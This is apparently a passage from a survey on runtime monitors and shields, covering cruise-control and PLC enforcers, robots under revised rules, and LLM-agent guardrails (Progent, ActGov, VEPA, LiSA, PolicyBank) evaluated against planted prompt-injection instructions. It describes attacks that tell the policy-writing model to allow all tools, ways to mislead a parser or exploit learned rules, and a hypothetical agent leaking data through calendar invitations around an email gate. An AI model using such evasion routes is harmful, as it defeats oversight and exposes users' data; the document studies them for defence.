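A monitor that acts only when it samples has to intervene early or respond late. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* avoids this because it predicts the motion up to the next sample and can act between clock ticks. The main test is a simulated cruise control that must keep a car more than 10 metres behind another car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. The enforcer's hybrid automaton has a mode for each type of command, such as accelerating or holding speed, and permits acceleration only when the distance is above 100 metres. A faulty controller sends one command per second.

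| Time | Distance | Controller's request | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.89 m | Accelerate | Holds the command back |
| 1.29 s | 100.02 m | None | Releases it |
| 5.22 s | 99.98 m | None | Inserts a command to hold speed |
| 9.00 s | 79.17 m | Accelerate | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 69.99 m | None | Inserts a command to slow down |

Without the enforcer, the same requests brought the car closer than 10 metres. An enforcer that could act only at whole seconds would have had to stop the acceleration at 5 seconds or let it continue until 6, when the car would have been travelling at 21.7 metres per second instead of 19.4.

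The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, during which a car at 19.4 metres per second travels 9 centimetres. That distance is small, but a safety argument must use the slowest response time, not the average. The test also covered just one scenario, on an ordinary computer with no physical car.

The enforcer interferes more than the 10-metre rule requires. The paper calculates that a car able to brake at 6 m/s² may travel at about 30 m/s at a distance of 70 metres, but the enforcer slowed a car travelling at 19.4 m/s at that distance. The proof of transparency applies to the automaton, whose few modes impose a stricter rule than the one people would write down.

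The paper's condition for enforceability comes close to the definition of a safe set. Every compliant state must have an action that leads to another compliant state. As printed, the condition is too weak because the model includes an action that leaves everything unchanged for an instant, and this action satisfies the condition even just before an unavoidable collision. The condition has to require an action that keeps the system compliant as time passes.

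### Controllers with a fixed scan cycle

Factories and water plants use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that repeat a scan cycle. In each cycle the controller reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands to pumps, valves and other equipment. If a cycle takes longer than a set limit, the controller stops with an error.

The length of the cycle determines how old the information behind a command can be. If a sensor value changes just after a reading, the next reading comes almost a full cycle later, and the resulting command goes out at the end of that second cycle. If a cycle takes 0.1 seconds, the response can take up to 0.2 seconds.

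*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) presents monitors for controllers that malware may have taken over. Each monitor is a finite-state edit automaton, which sends a required command itself if the controller fails to. Lanotte and colleagues assume that the controller finishes each scan in less than half the permitted time. They prove that the monitor never leaves the controller stuck, which matters because the plant keeps running while the controller waits.

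The monitor runs on a separate device between the controller and the plant, with no internet or USB connection. Lanotte and colleagues forbid any change to it while the plant is running. They think its rules should follow from the physics of the plant, so that engineers can update the controller without changing the monitor. The ban removes a route for attackers, but it also rules out revising the policy from outside. If engineers know the possible revisions in advance, they can build all of them into one fixed automaton. For example, an operator could select one of three maximum water levels with a hardwired switch, and the monitor would treat the switch's position as another sensor reading.

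### Changing a rule while the robot is moving

A robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when staff close off an area that begins 1.5 metres ahead. Its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and decelerate it at 1 m/s². It covers 0.4 metres before the brakes act and another 2 metres while braking, so it needs 2.4 metres to stop. If it can only brake, it will enter the area at about 1.3 metres per second and stop 0.9 metres inside, whatever command the monitor sends. At an initial speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would have needed 1.425 metres and stopped just short of the area.

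In general, a robot with speed *v*, reaction time τ and braking *b* can respect a line at distance *d* only if

*d* ≥ *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*).

This inequality describes the new rule's safe set. By Basin and colleagues' condition, a monitor can enforce the line only if the revision always arrives while the robot is inside that set. Therefore, either the revision rule must account for the robot's speed, or the robot must limit its speed in case a revision arrives.

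Engineers can calculate the speed limit by treating a revision as one of the environment's moves in the shield's game. A state is then safe only if the robot could also obey any rule that might come next. The speed limit depends on how close to the robot a new line may appear.

| Shortest distance at which a new line may appear | Highest speed the robot may use |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.82 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.54 m/s |
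| 2.4 m | 2.00 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 2.26 m/s |

If a line may appear directly in front of the robot, the robot can never move, just as a gate would have to block every payment if the cap might drop to zero at any time. Communication delay also increases the required distance. If the revision takes half a second to reach a robot travelling at 2 metres per second, the line must be at least 3.4 metres away when staff draw it.

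The staff may prefer a faster robot and accept that it cannot obey every revision immediately. They then need a transition policy for states outside the new safe set. It might require the robot to brake fully and back slowly out of the closed area. The monitor can enforce this because it controls the commands. The policy resembles a transition requirement in dynamic controller update, except that the equations of motion provide a deadline, since the robot stops within 2.2 seconds. But if the staff closed the area because of a gas leak, perhaps the robot should drive straight through instead of stopping.

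A lower speed limit also needs a transition policy. When a near miss halves the delivery robot's limit from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second, a robot with the same brakes and reaction time needs 0.95 seconds and about 1.1 metres to comply.

Shi and colleagues let their system narrow an agent's permissions automatically, but for a robot this can be dangerous even if the new rule doesn't restrict where it may go. Suppose an operator limits braking to 0.5 m/s² to protect a fragile parcel. At 2 m/s, the robot now needs 4.4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the stairs, it can no longer stop in time, though it could have before the change. The operator could avoid this by applying the limit only to the controller and keeping full braking available to the monitor.

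Adding another monitor is not always safe either. Schneider's monitors can't conflict because they only stop the program, but two shields may require opposite commands. If a cart is following the robot closely, a shield for the closed area may require braking while a shield against rear collisions forbids it. No command then satisfies both shields, even though each could be satisfied alone. Engineers therefore have to compute one shield for the combined rules, which takes time. The pedestrian shield of Cano Córdoba and colleagues took 0.8 seconds to compute when it assumed no delay and 119 seconds when it allowed for a delay of three steps. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 238 metres in 119 seconds, so unless engineers prepared the new shield in advance, the robot has to stop or continue under the old one until the new one is ready.

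The monitor can update a barrier function faster if only the position of the line changes. It puts the new distance into *h*, and the argument about the brakes still holds, provided the robot is inside the new safe set. A different kind of rule needs a new function and a new proof.

The monitor also has to recalculate when it will next check. Malik proves that shrinking the permitted region can never lengthen the time until the next response is due. For example, if the gap between the two cars is 10 metres and may close at 8.5 metres per second, a minimum gap of 3 metres gives the follower 0.82 seconds before it could break the rule. Raising the minimum to 4 metres leaves only 0.71 seconds, so a check already scheduled for 0.8 seconds would come too late.

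## Experiments with software agents whose rules are revised

The proofs show whether a monitor can enforce a revised rule, but not whether the revision was good. A language model often writes the revisions for software agents, and only experiments can show how often it gets the rules wrong. Some tested systems revise an agent's permissions during a single task, as the agent learns what the task involves. Others keep one set of rules for many tasks and change it when users or developers report mistakes.

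### Permissions that change during one task

Progent, the gate that checks tool calls against a list of rules, can revise an agent's permissions after every tool result. Its rules can set conditions on a call's arguments, such as a list of permitted recipients. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it. When Progent blocks a call, it normally sends the agent a message giving the reason and telling it to finish the task another way. Developers can instead set Progent to end the run or ask the user.

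A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. After each tool call, the model judges whether the policy may need an update. Its prompt contains the request and the call but not the result, so text planted in the result cannot influence this judgment. If an update may be needed, the model receives the result in a second prompt and writes a new policy. Planted text can influence this second step, so a solver then compares the new policy with the old one.

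An update from policy P to policy P′ is a narrowing if P already allows every tool call that P′ allows, and an expansion otherwise. To check this, the solver searches each tool for arguments that P′ would accept and P would not. For example, if the old policy allows email only to fifty colleagues and the new one allows email only to a supplier who was not on the old list, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even though the new policy allows far fewer recipients.

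Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between two approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

This holds even if an attacker controls the model that writes the updates. It does not show that the first policy was narrow enough, and it offers no protection once someone approves a harmful expansion. An organisation can limit the damage by adding its own fixed rules, because no later policy can allow a call that those rules forbid.

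The guarantee also applies only to single calls, not whole runs. A rule that allows transfers of up to 200 euros to a supplier allows any number of them. Since conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, no single Progent policy can express the email assistant's daily cap. The model could imitate a cap by lowering the limit after each transfer, and Progent would apply each reduction automatically, but there is no guarantee that the model will lower the limit every time.

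### How often attacks succeed against Progent

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios with similar attacks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agent and wrote the policies. Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user.

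| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed without Progent | Attacks that succeed with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent.

Most of the fall in attack success on AgentDojo came from the first policy. When Progent kept that policy for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, so revision can account for only a small part of the fall from 39.9 percent. The main reason to revise the policy is that some tasks need permissions that can't be predicted from the request. The agent completed more tasks when all updates were allowed than under the fixed policy, and attacks succeeded slightly less often. The safest automatic setting applied updates that narrowed the policy and refused any that expanded it.

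With a human reviewer, no attack succeeded. However, this reviewer always refused unrestricted access to sensitive tools such as money transfers, and always rejected an expansion that added a malicious address. The result therefore shows how Progent performs when the reviewer recognises the attacker's address, which a busy user might not.

Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so a user would not have to answer many questions. But any attack that needs a new permission would have to get it through one of these expansions, and a user who is used to approving harmless requests could fail to notice a harmful one.

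Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without already knowing which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand using such knowledge reduced attack success to zero.

Newer models resist many of these attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. Progent still blocked more than 90 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded, but there were far fewer of these than with GPT-4o.

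Progent cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions of the legitimate task. For example, two AgentDojo attacks persuade the agent to book the wrong hotel. Booking hotels is part of the task, so a rule about permitted tools doesn't help, and Shi and colleagues left both attacks out of their tests.

### A policy that stays fixed but tracks the run

A monitor can also respond to what has happened in a run without changing its rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that fills in a record before each tool call. The record's fixed fields include whether the call sends data outside, whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. The monitor applies its rules to this record and a list of the tools and resources that the current task needs.

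Revision takes place only before deployment. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, logs of harmless tasks and logs of attacks that got through. The harmless tasks expose rules that are too strict, and the attacks expose missing ones. A solver then searches for a record on which the draft rules' decision would break a safety requirement. Every field in a record has a finite list of possible values, so the search can cover all possible records. If the solver finds a counterexample, the model revises the draft. Once none remains, an administrator reviews the rules.

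Suppose a safety requirement forbids sending messages to addresses taken from untrusted content, and a draft rule allows any message the user has approved. The solver would return a record in which the address came from untrusted content and the user approved the message. The people writing the rule must then decide whether approval should override the requirement.

ActGov compares the rules with stated safety requirements, so it can catch a dangerous permission that was there from the start, but only if one of the requirements covers it. Progent's solver would miss such a permission because it compares new permissions with old ones.

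Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, another benchmark of planted instructions. They report that it reduced attack success more than existing defences and preserved the agent's ability to complete tasks. The monitor does not have to run the solver during a task, but it cannot respond to a newly discovered attack until another round of drafting, checking and review is complete.

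### Rules learned from feedback on many tasks

Three related systems learn from mistakes across many tasks. All three come from groups at Google and share some authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) revises a set of formal rules while the system is in use. A language model first converts the agent's behaviour into a typed event, which records who acted, what they did, the kind of data, the recipient, the purpose and similar facts. Each rule lists conditions on these facts and ends in "allow" or "refuse". For example, a rule might refuse any event that sends confidential data to an outside recipient. If no active rule applies, another mechanism, such as a language model, has to decide.

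An update has four steps:

1. **Proposal.** A language model sees past decisions that the policy got wrong, along with correct decisions that earlier proposals would have broken. It proposes changes to the rules, up to 30 candidate policies per update.
2. **Conflict check.** A program rejects a candidate if any two of its rules could give opposite decisions on the same event. It returns an example of the conflict to the model.
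3. **Selection.** Each remaining candidate receives one score for repairing mistakes and another for preserving correct decisions. The system chooses the candidate whose lower score is highest.
4. **Activation.** A rule in the chosen policy affects decisions only once enough labelled events support it. Later contradictions can deactivate it.

The rule "refuse to send confidential data outside" conflicts with "allow anything the user has authorised", because a user may authorise sending a confidential file to an outside lawyer. The model has to narrow one of the rules. The conflict check ensures that the rules give one answer in this case, but it cannot determine whether that answer is right.

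The activation step treats a rule's error rate *q* as unknown and starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* events that support the rule and *c* that contradict it, *q* has the distribution Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *s*). The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5 percent. With no contradictions, the median is

1 − 2^(−1/(*s* + 1)),

which first falls below 0.05 at *s* = 13. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting events, and two raise it to about 51.

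A rule can become active after 13 supporting events and no contradictions, when the probability that *q* exceeds 5 percent is still 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent. For 95 percent confidence that *q* is below 5 percent, a rule would need 58 supporting events and no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could become active when feedback is scarce, and operators can set a stricter standard. They also acknowledge that the events that led the model to propose a rule count as evidence for it, which makes a new rule look more reliable than it is. Counting only later events would avoid this, but the rule would take longer to become active.

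### How well VEPA's rules perform

Nguyen and colleagues used 1,476 recorded agent runs from ASSEBench-Safety, 817 from ASSEBench-Security and 1,000 from ATBench. In each round, VEPA decided a batch of cases, received the correct answers for half of them and revised its rules. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced the typed events, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the rule changes. The baselines included a language model without memory, two guardrails that keep written notes about past mistakes (AGrail and LiSA), and two older algorithms that learn rules from examples (Hoeffding Tree and RIPPER). The researchers averaged the results over five random orderings.

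The tests measure macro-F1, which penalizes both missed violations and unnecessary refusals and weights "allow" and "refuse" equally. A perfect guardrail scores 1, while one that refuses everything scores 0.33 on a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, ahead of the next best method by 0.02 and 0.09. On a stream that mixed all three benchmarks, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail. All methods were scored on the same events, but only on those that VEPA's active rules could decide. By the last round, the rules covered between 80 and 89 percent of new events, depending on the benchmark. If the rules tend to cover easier events, these scores are a poor guide to performance on the rest. VEPA also scored highest in a test on all events, in which a language model decided those the rules did not cover.

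The conflict check contributed more to the score than the evidence requirement did. In a comparison that counted every undecided event as an error, the score fell by 0.13 when the check and its associated verification were removed, and by 0.03 when every new rule was activated immediately.

VEPA also preserved earlier correct decisions better than the other methods. Among cases that every method had originally decided correctly, VEPA's updates reversed 3.8 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for LiSA and 12.7 percent for RIPPER. VEPA still reversed some correct decisions because its selection step may accept some new errors in exchange for fixing old ones.

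These experiments tested judgment of recorded behaviour, which is easier than operating a gate. VEPA's parser is prompted to reduce a whole agent trace to one event describing what the agent did, attempted or refused. A gate has to allow or block an action before it happens, when part of that trace does not yet exist.

### Written advice instead of binding rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves a language-model guardrail unchanged and gives it advice learned from its mistakes. At the end of each day, another model turns the reported mistakes into general statements, such as that sharing public information is appropriate even for people in confidential roles. A general statement can be too broad when similar cases need different decisions, so LiSA looks for groups of such cases and adds narrower advice on when each decision applies. For example, coworkers may need to share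 information for routine coordination, but should not share a client's insurance details without a clear need.

LiSA shows a general statement to the guardrail only if the reports give 95 percent confidence that the statement is right at least 55 percent of the time. That takes about five supporting reports with no contradictions, or about seven with one contradiction. Narrower advice doesn't have to pass this test. VEPA sets a much lower limit on the error rate but requires only about 50 percent confidence that a rule meets it. LiSA's guardrail can disregard poor advice, whereas an active VEPA rule determines the decision by itself.

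Kim and colleagues simulated ten days of use on two privacy benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, and five days on AgentHarm, which tests for harmful agent behaviour. The guardrail processed 50 or 60 cases a day and received corrections only for its mistakes. They measured its progress on a separate set of cases that it never learned from.

With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, LiSA's average macro-F1 on the last day was 0.962, compared with 0.818 for the same model without memory. An adapted version of ReasoningBank, which stores general lessons but has neither the narrower advice nor the confidence test, scored 0.936. Removing LiSA's narrower advice reduced its score to 0.931, while removing the confidence test reduced it only to 0.959. LiSA also had the highest score with Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored much lower in the VEPA study, but that study used other benchmarks and a different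 scoring method, so the scores are not comparable.

### When the written policy is wrong

The other systems mostly treat a mistake as a failure to recognise unsafe behaviour. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) studies agents that follow the written policy correctly but get the wrong result because the policy does not express what the organisation wants. In one example, an airline's policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. The airline also wants to compensate delayed customers who keep their booking, but an agent that takes the text literally will refuse them.

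A developer tests the agent before deployment and explains what it should have done. A language model then reviews the run and can add or revise an entry in the agent's memory. Each entry covers one use of a tool, such as cancelling an insured booking, and lists the conditions the agent must check. The agent looks up the relevant entries during a conversation, but no separate gate enforces them.

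Choi and colleagues used airline and retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They found tasks where the benchmark's expected answer contradicted its written policy and treated the expected answer as the organisation's real requirement. They then wrote 21 related airline tasks and 9 retail tasks to test whether an agent could apply a correction to other cases.

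| Agent and type of task | Success with the written policy alone | Success with ReasoningBank | Success with PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 45% | 78% |

The related tasks came immediately after the one that produced the correction and involved the same fault in the policy. The results therefore show that agents can apply a fresh correction to similar cases, but they are weaker evidence that agents can remember a correction and apply it months later. Success was also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro with PolicyBank solved 74 percent of the airline tasks on an average attempt, but it solved only 48 percent of them on all four attempts.

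One revision caused a new mistake, which a later revision corrected. The written policy allowed refunds to insured customers who cancelled because of illness or bad weather, but the real requirement covered other unforeseen reasons too. After feedback on one task, the model broadened the policy entry so far that the agent later let an ineligible customer cancel voluntarily. After feedback on that case, the model separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The mistake did no harm in testing, but after deployment the airline might have paid the refund before the policy was corrected.

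### What each system checks before a rule takes effect

The five systems protect against different kinds of bad revision.

| System | Check before a new rule takes effect | Example of a bad rule that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A solver finds any new permissions, and the approver must accept them | A harmful permission that the user approves |
| ActGov | A solver tests the rules against safety requirements, and an administrator reviews them | A dangerous rule that no safety requirement covers |
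| VEPA | A program rejects conflicting rules, and labelled events must support each rule | A rule that worked on common cases but fails on a rare one |
| LiSA | General advice needs enough supporting reports | Narrow advice based on a mislabelled case |
| PolicyBank | A language model reviews the run and the developer's feedback | A correction that the model applies too broadly |

Of these systems, only Progent's basic procedure treats granting permissions differently from removing them. VEPA and LiSA used the same evidence threshold for "allow" and "refuse" in their tests, but both support separate thresholds. An operator could set a higher one for rules that allow, since an unnecessary refusal usually does less harm than a leaked file or a lost payment. However, Kim and colleagues say that their simulations do not show how well separate thresholds would control the two kinds of error.

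A rule can also pass one system's check and fail another's. Thirteen successful emails could activate a VEPA rule that allows a new type of message, but Progent would treat the same change as an expansion and send it to the approver. Progent would automatically accept a narrower rule that stops the assistant from sending confirmations that are still due, while feedback from annoyed recipients might eventually deactivate the same rule in VEPA.

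### Wrong and sparse feedback

Kim and colleagues imitated mistaken users by reversing some labels in the reports before LiSA learned from them. The table gives macro-F1 on the last day.

| Method | All labels correct | 10% of labels reversed | 20% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

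The confidence test mattered much more when some labels were wrong than when all were correct. With a fifth of the labels wrong, LiSA scored 0.854 without the test, slightly below ReasoningBank. Using only the percentage of reports that supported a statement gave 0.883. A percentage alone treats one supporting report out of one as perfect, so LiSA's test also takes the number of reports into account.

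With 10 percent of labels reversed, VEPA's score on the mixed stream fell from 0.86 to 0.81. AGrail scored 0.77 and LiSA 0.76 on the same events. But with this much noise, even a perfect rule would appear to be wrong 10 percent of the time, which exceeds the 5 percent limit in VEPA's activation test. The rule could still become active by luck, because there is about a 25 percent chance that its first 13 labels are all correct. As more labels arrived, its apparent error rate would approach 10 percent and VEPA would deactivate it. The score of 0.81 would not reflect this loss, because it counts only events that active rules decided. LiSA's 55 percent threshold tolerates more wrong labels but also lets less reliable advice through.

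Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. If a whole department wrongly believes it may share client files with a contractor, its reports will all support the same bad rule, and neither confidence test will detect the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested one kind of concentrated error by corrupting labels only on cases of planted instructions, up to 10 percent of all labels the methods received. VEPA still improved from 0.68 to 0.83, but its lead over the next-best method shrank to 0.02.

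VEPA scored 0.86 on the mixed stream when it received labels for half of the cases, and still scored 0.79 when it received labels for only 5 percent. At 5 percent, the next best methods scored 0.74. This advantage is modest, since the results varied by about 0.04 between orderings of the data.

PolicyBank's results depended on the content of the feedback. When developers only marked each airline run as a pass or a failure, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 31 percent success on the related tasks and completed none of them on all four attempts. Explaining what the agent should have done raised the average to 74 percent, and a human-written correction to the policy raised it to 90 percent. A failure mark does not identify the faulty clause, so the model still has to find it. Choi and colleagues leave wrong or hostile feedback to future work.

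Feedback in real use also depends on the guardrail's own decisions. LiSA receives a report only when it makes a mistake, so advice that leads to correct decisions produces no reports that support it. A refusal can also prevent people from learning that it was wrong. If a rule blocks every email to a new supplier, nobody finds out whether those emails would have been harmless unless someone complains or reviews the blocked messages.

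### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray's warning about logs from an unblocked agent applies to these experiments too. An agent's reaction to a block can change both its usefulness and its safety against harms that the rules do not cover.

Suppose two assistants behave identically when nothing blocks them. In 20 of 100 tasks, each emails personal data to someone who is not on the approved list. An evaluator who tested a gate on the logs of these tasks would predict that it prevents 20 leaks and leaves 80 tasks complete. With a real gate, the first assistant asks the user to approve the recipient and properly completes 15 of the blocked tasks, for a total of 95. The second puts the data in a calendar invitation, which the email rule does not cover, so it completes all 100 tasks and leaks the data in 20. Because the original logs are the same for both assistants, no analysis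 of them could distinguish the two.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded runs so that every method would face exactly the same behaviour, which makes the comparison between methods fairer. But a recorded agent never reacts to a refusal, so their scores measure classification and cannot show what an agent would do after VEPA blocked it. They suggest AgentDojo as one way to test the system with a live agent.

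In the Progent experiments, a blocked agent receives an error message and continues, so the attack and task results reflect what it tries next. These results cover only particular agents and one style of message. A more capable agent might be better at finding legitimate alternatives to a blocked action, or at getting around the rules.

Revising the rules makes experiments harder because each new rule changes the agent's later behaviour, which is the evidence for the next revision. To compare two versions of the rules, an operator therefore has to run the agent under both, preferably in a test environment where a bad action does no damage.

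### Unfamiliar actions, misread events and attackers who adapt

A benchmark contains a limited set of tools and situations, so it cannot test how a monitor will handle an action outside that set. Progent blocks such calls by default, which is safe but may stop the task. VEPA's coverage figures apply to events that resemble the ones it learned from, and a new tool or type of customer could lower them. VEPA's vocabulary is also fixed, so revised rules cannot distinguish a safe message from an unsafe one if the difference depends on a fact that the typed event has no field for.

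Errors can also enter before the rules apply, because VEPA and ActGov both use a language model to turn text into structured facts, and the model will sometimes get them wrong. Some of these errors show up in VEPA's tests, which compare its final decision with the correct one. But an attacker who knows about this step could write text to mislead the model, and the recorded runs were not designed to test that.

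VEPA's parser records "unknown" for any fact it cannot determine. A condition such as "the data is not confidential" is then true, because "unknown" is a different value from "confidential". A rule that allows all data that is not confidential would therefore allow a file whose status is unknown, unless the rule's author also excluded "unknown".

Shi and colleagues tested three attacks designed against Progent. One planted an instruction telling the model to allow all tools whenever it updated the policy. Another told the model to permit whatever the attack required, and the third used an automated system to search for effective wording. Progent approved every expansion of the policy, yet these attacks succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones. The results are encouraging, but they cover only three methods, and attackers can look for others.

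An attacker may also exploit rules that the system learned from honest behaviour. Suppose an assistant has sent internal reports to the company's outside accountant 13 times, and users marked every case as correct. VEPA could then activate a rule that allows internal reports to be sent to outside recipients. Its typed events describe recipients by category, so the rule would also apply to an attacker's address. Once the rule was active, the attacker could plant an instruction to send a report, without having corrupted any feedback.

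## Experiments with learning agents, robots and aircraft

A shield blocks actions according to a model of its environment, so revising the model changes what it blocks even if the safety rule stays the same. Suppose engineers find that the pipe into the hot-water tank can deliver 3 litres per second, not 2. To prevent overflow, the shield must now stop the valve from opening above 90 litres instead of 93. Most experiments with learning agents revise the model from a record of what has happened so far, and some also revise the rule. These experiments all took place in simulation. Researchers have changed the rules of real drones in flight, but people wrote the new rules.

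### Traffic lights that follow the traffic

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) attached a shield to simulated traffic lights. The controller gave each direction a green light for 20 seconds at a time, and the shield could overrule it. The shield's objective was to keep the queues in the two directions equal, with a fixed penalty for each intervention. There was no safety rule, so the experiment measured waiting times rather than violations.

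The shield's model estimates how likely each change in the queues is. After each step, the program multiplies its old counts for the current situation by a factor λ and adds 1 to the count for what has just happened, so older observations count for less. Most of the experiments used λ = 0.3. Once a situation has come up several times, the latest observation accounts for about 70 percent of the estimate, so the model can follow a sudden change but its estimates are noisy. Other values of λ made little difference to the waiting times.

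At one junction, traffic shifted after 500 seconds so that 65 percent of all cars arrived on the same road. Queues built up under the unshielded controller. Computing a new shield every 500 seconds cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. The improvement came later when interventions were penalized more heavily, because the first model counted queues only up to three cars and so could not distinguish a queue of three on one road from a queue of thirty on the other. Each update raised the limit to the longest queue observed. Shields at six junctions on a map of Helsinki gave similar results after a simulated highway closure.

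Recomputing the shield took 0.2 seconds for queues of up to 10 cars and 15.5 seconds for queues of up to 30. An earlier method, which treated the controller as an opponent, took more than ten minutes for queues of up to 9.

### A shield that starts without a model

Pranger and colleagues knew which situations could follow which and had to estimate only the probabilities. Waga, Castellano and colleagues worked without this knowledge in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). Their agents use reinforcement learning: they try actions and adjust their controllers to earn more reward. While the agents learn, another program builds an automaton from the record of actions and results.

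The program starts with a separate state for every history and then merges states that seem to behave alike. If turning left after one history led into a wall, the shield also blocks a left turn after every history merged with it. This can prevent a crash that the agent has never experienced, but a mistaken merge blocks harmless actions. The standard algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict it. Waga and colleagues merge them only if the record contains the same sufficiently long sequence of events after both.

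The automaton has no transition for an action that the agent has never tried. An ordinary shield would block such an action, so the agent would never learn anything new. This shield therefore allows every action unless there is evidence against it, which means it can prevent violations only after some have occurred.

Waga and colleagues tested the shield on seven simulated tasks, with 30 runs of each. It reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven. In a car-racing game, the number was 77 percent lower than without a shield and 70 percent lower than with safe padding, a method that learns a model but does not merge states. In a grid with a second robot that moved at random, the reduction was much smaller, from about 6,996 to 5,623.

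In that grid, the finished controllers were also less safe than those trained without a shield, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73 percent of test episodes rather than 80 percent. Waga and colleagues think the shield generalised too broadly and blocked useful exploration. Computing the shield also added time. The largest increase in the study was in a driving task, which went from 14 minutes to almost three hours.

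### Repairing a specification whose assumptions fail

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, revise the rule as well as the model. Their specifications have two parts, assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet as long as the assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, their system repairs the specification in four steps:

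1. A checker detects an event that violates an assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what happened.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still meet every guarantee. If it can, the program builds a new shield.
4. If it cannot, the learning program weakens the guarantees until the system can meet them, and the synthesis program builds a shield for the weaker version.

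The main example is a simulated mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, but it must stay off after methane appears because the pump could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees conflict. The repaired specification requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held, then worked in one where it could fail. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent followed the repaired rules throughout. The reward is negative because it consists of penalties for electricity use, switching and high water, so values closer to zero are better.

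| Controller | Compliant episodes in training | Compliant episodes after the change | Average reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with a repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

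The repaired shield restored compliance with little loss of reward. The fixed shield in the table enforced both guarantees where it could and let the agent's action through when the two conflicted. A single bad action makes an episode fail, so the agent that scored 0 percent did not necessarily break the rules all the time. Agents trained to respect constraints by two standard methods, without a shield, also complied in training, but did so in only about 1 percent of episodes after the change.

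However, the test measured compliance with the weakened rule, and a mine can flood while complying with it. Methane lasts four steps on average in this simulation, and at the highest inflow, four steps without pumping are enough for the water to rise from the "high" level to the maximum. Georgescu and colleagues chose which guarantee to weaken by assuming that pumping in methane was worse than letting the water rise, a judgment about danger that logic alone could not settle.

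They also wanted the system to clear high water eventually. The system cannot guarantee this if methane might stay forever, so they added the assumption that methane always clears again for at least two steps in a row. This is a liveness assumption, so the checker can warn that methane has lasted a long time but can never establish that a repair is due.

The other test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that each step under water used one unit of oxygen, but in the test usage doubled once the level fell to 48. The repair allowed for the faster rate and dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers in two of the depth zones. With the repaired shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen, whereas it ran out in every test episode with the original shield. A shield built in advance for the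 faster rate was equally safe. The agent earned an average reward of 76 with that shield and 59 with the repaired one, but the results varied too much between runs to show a real difference.

According to the specification's numbers, oxygen use doubled just early enough for the submarine to surface safely. The submarine needs 23 steps to rise from the greatest depth, and the 48 units it had left last 24 steps at the doubled rate. If use had doubled with 40 units left, the oxygen would have lasted only 20 steps, and no repair could have saved a submarine at the bottom. The original shield would have allowed it to be there, because 40 units were more than enough at the old rate. A repaired shield can therefore start with the system already outside its new safe set, as with the robot that was too close to a newly closed area to stop.

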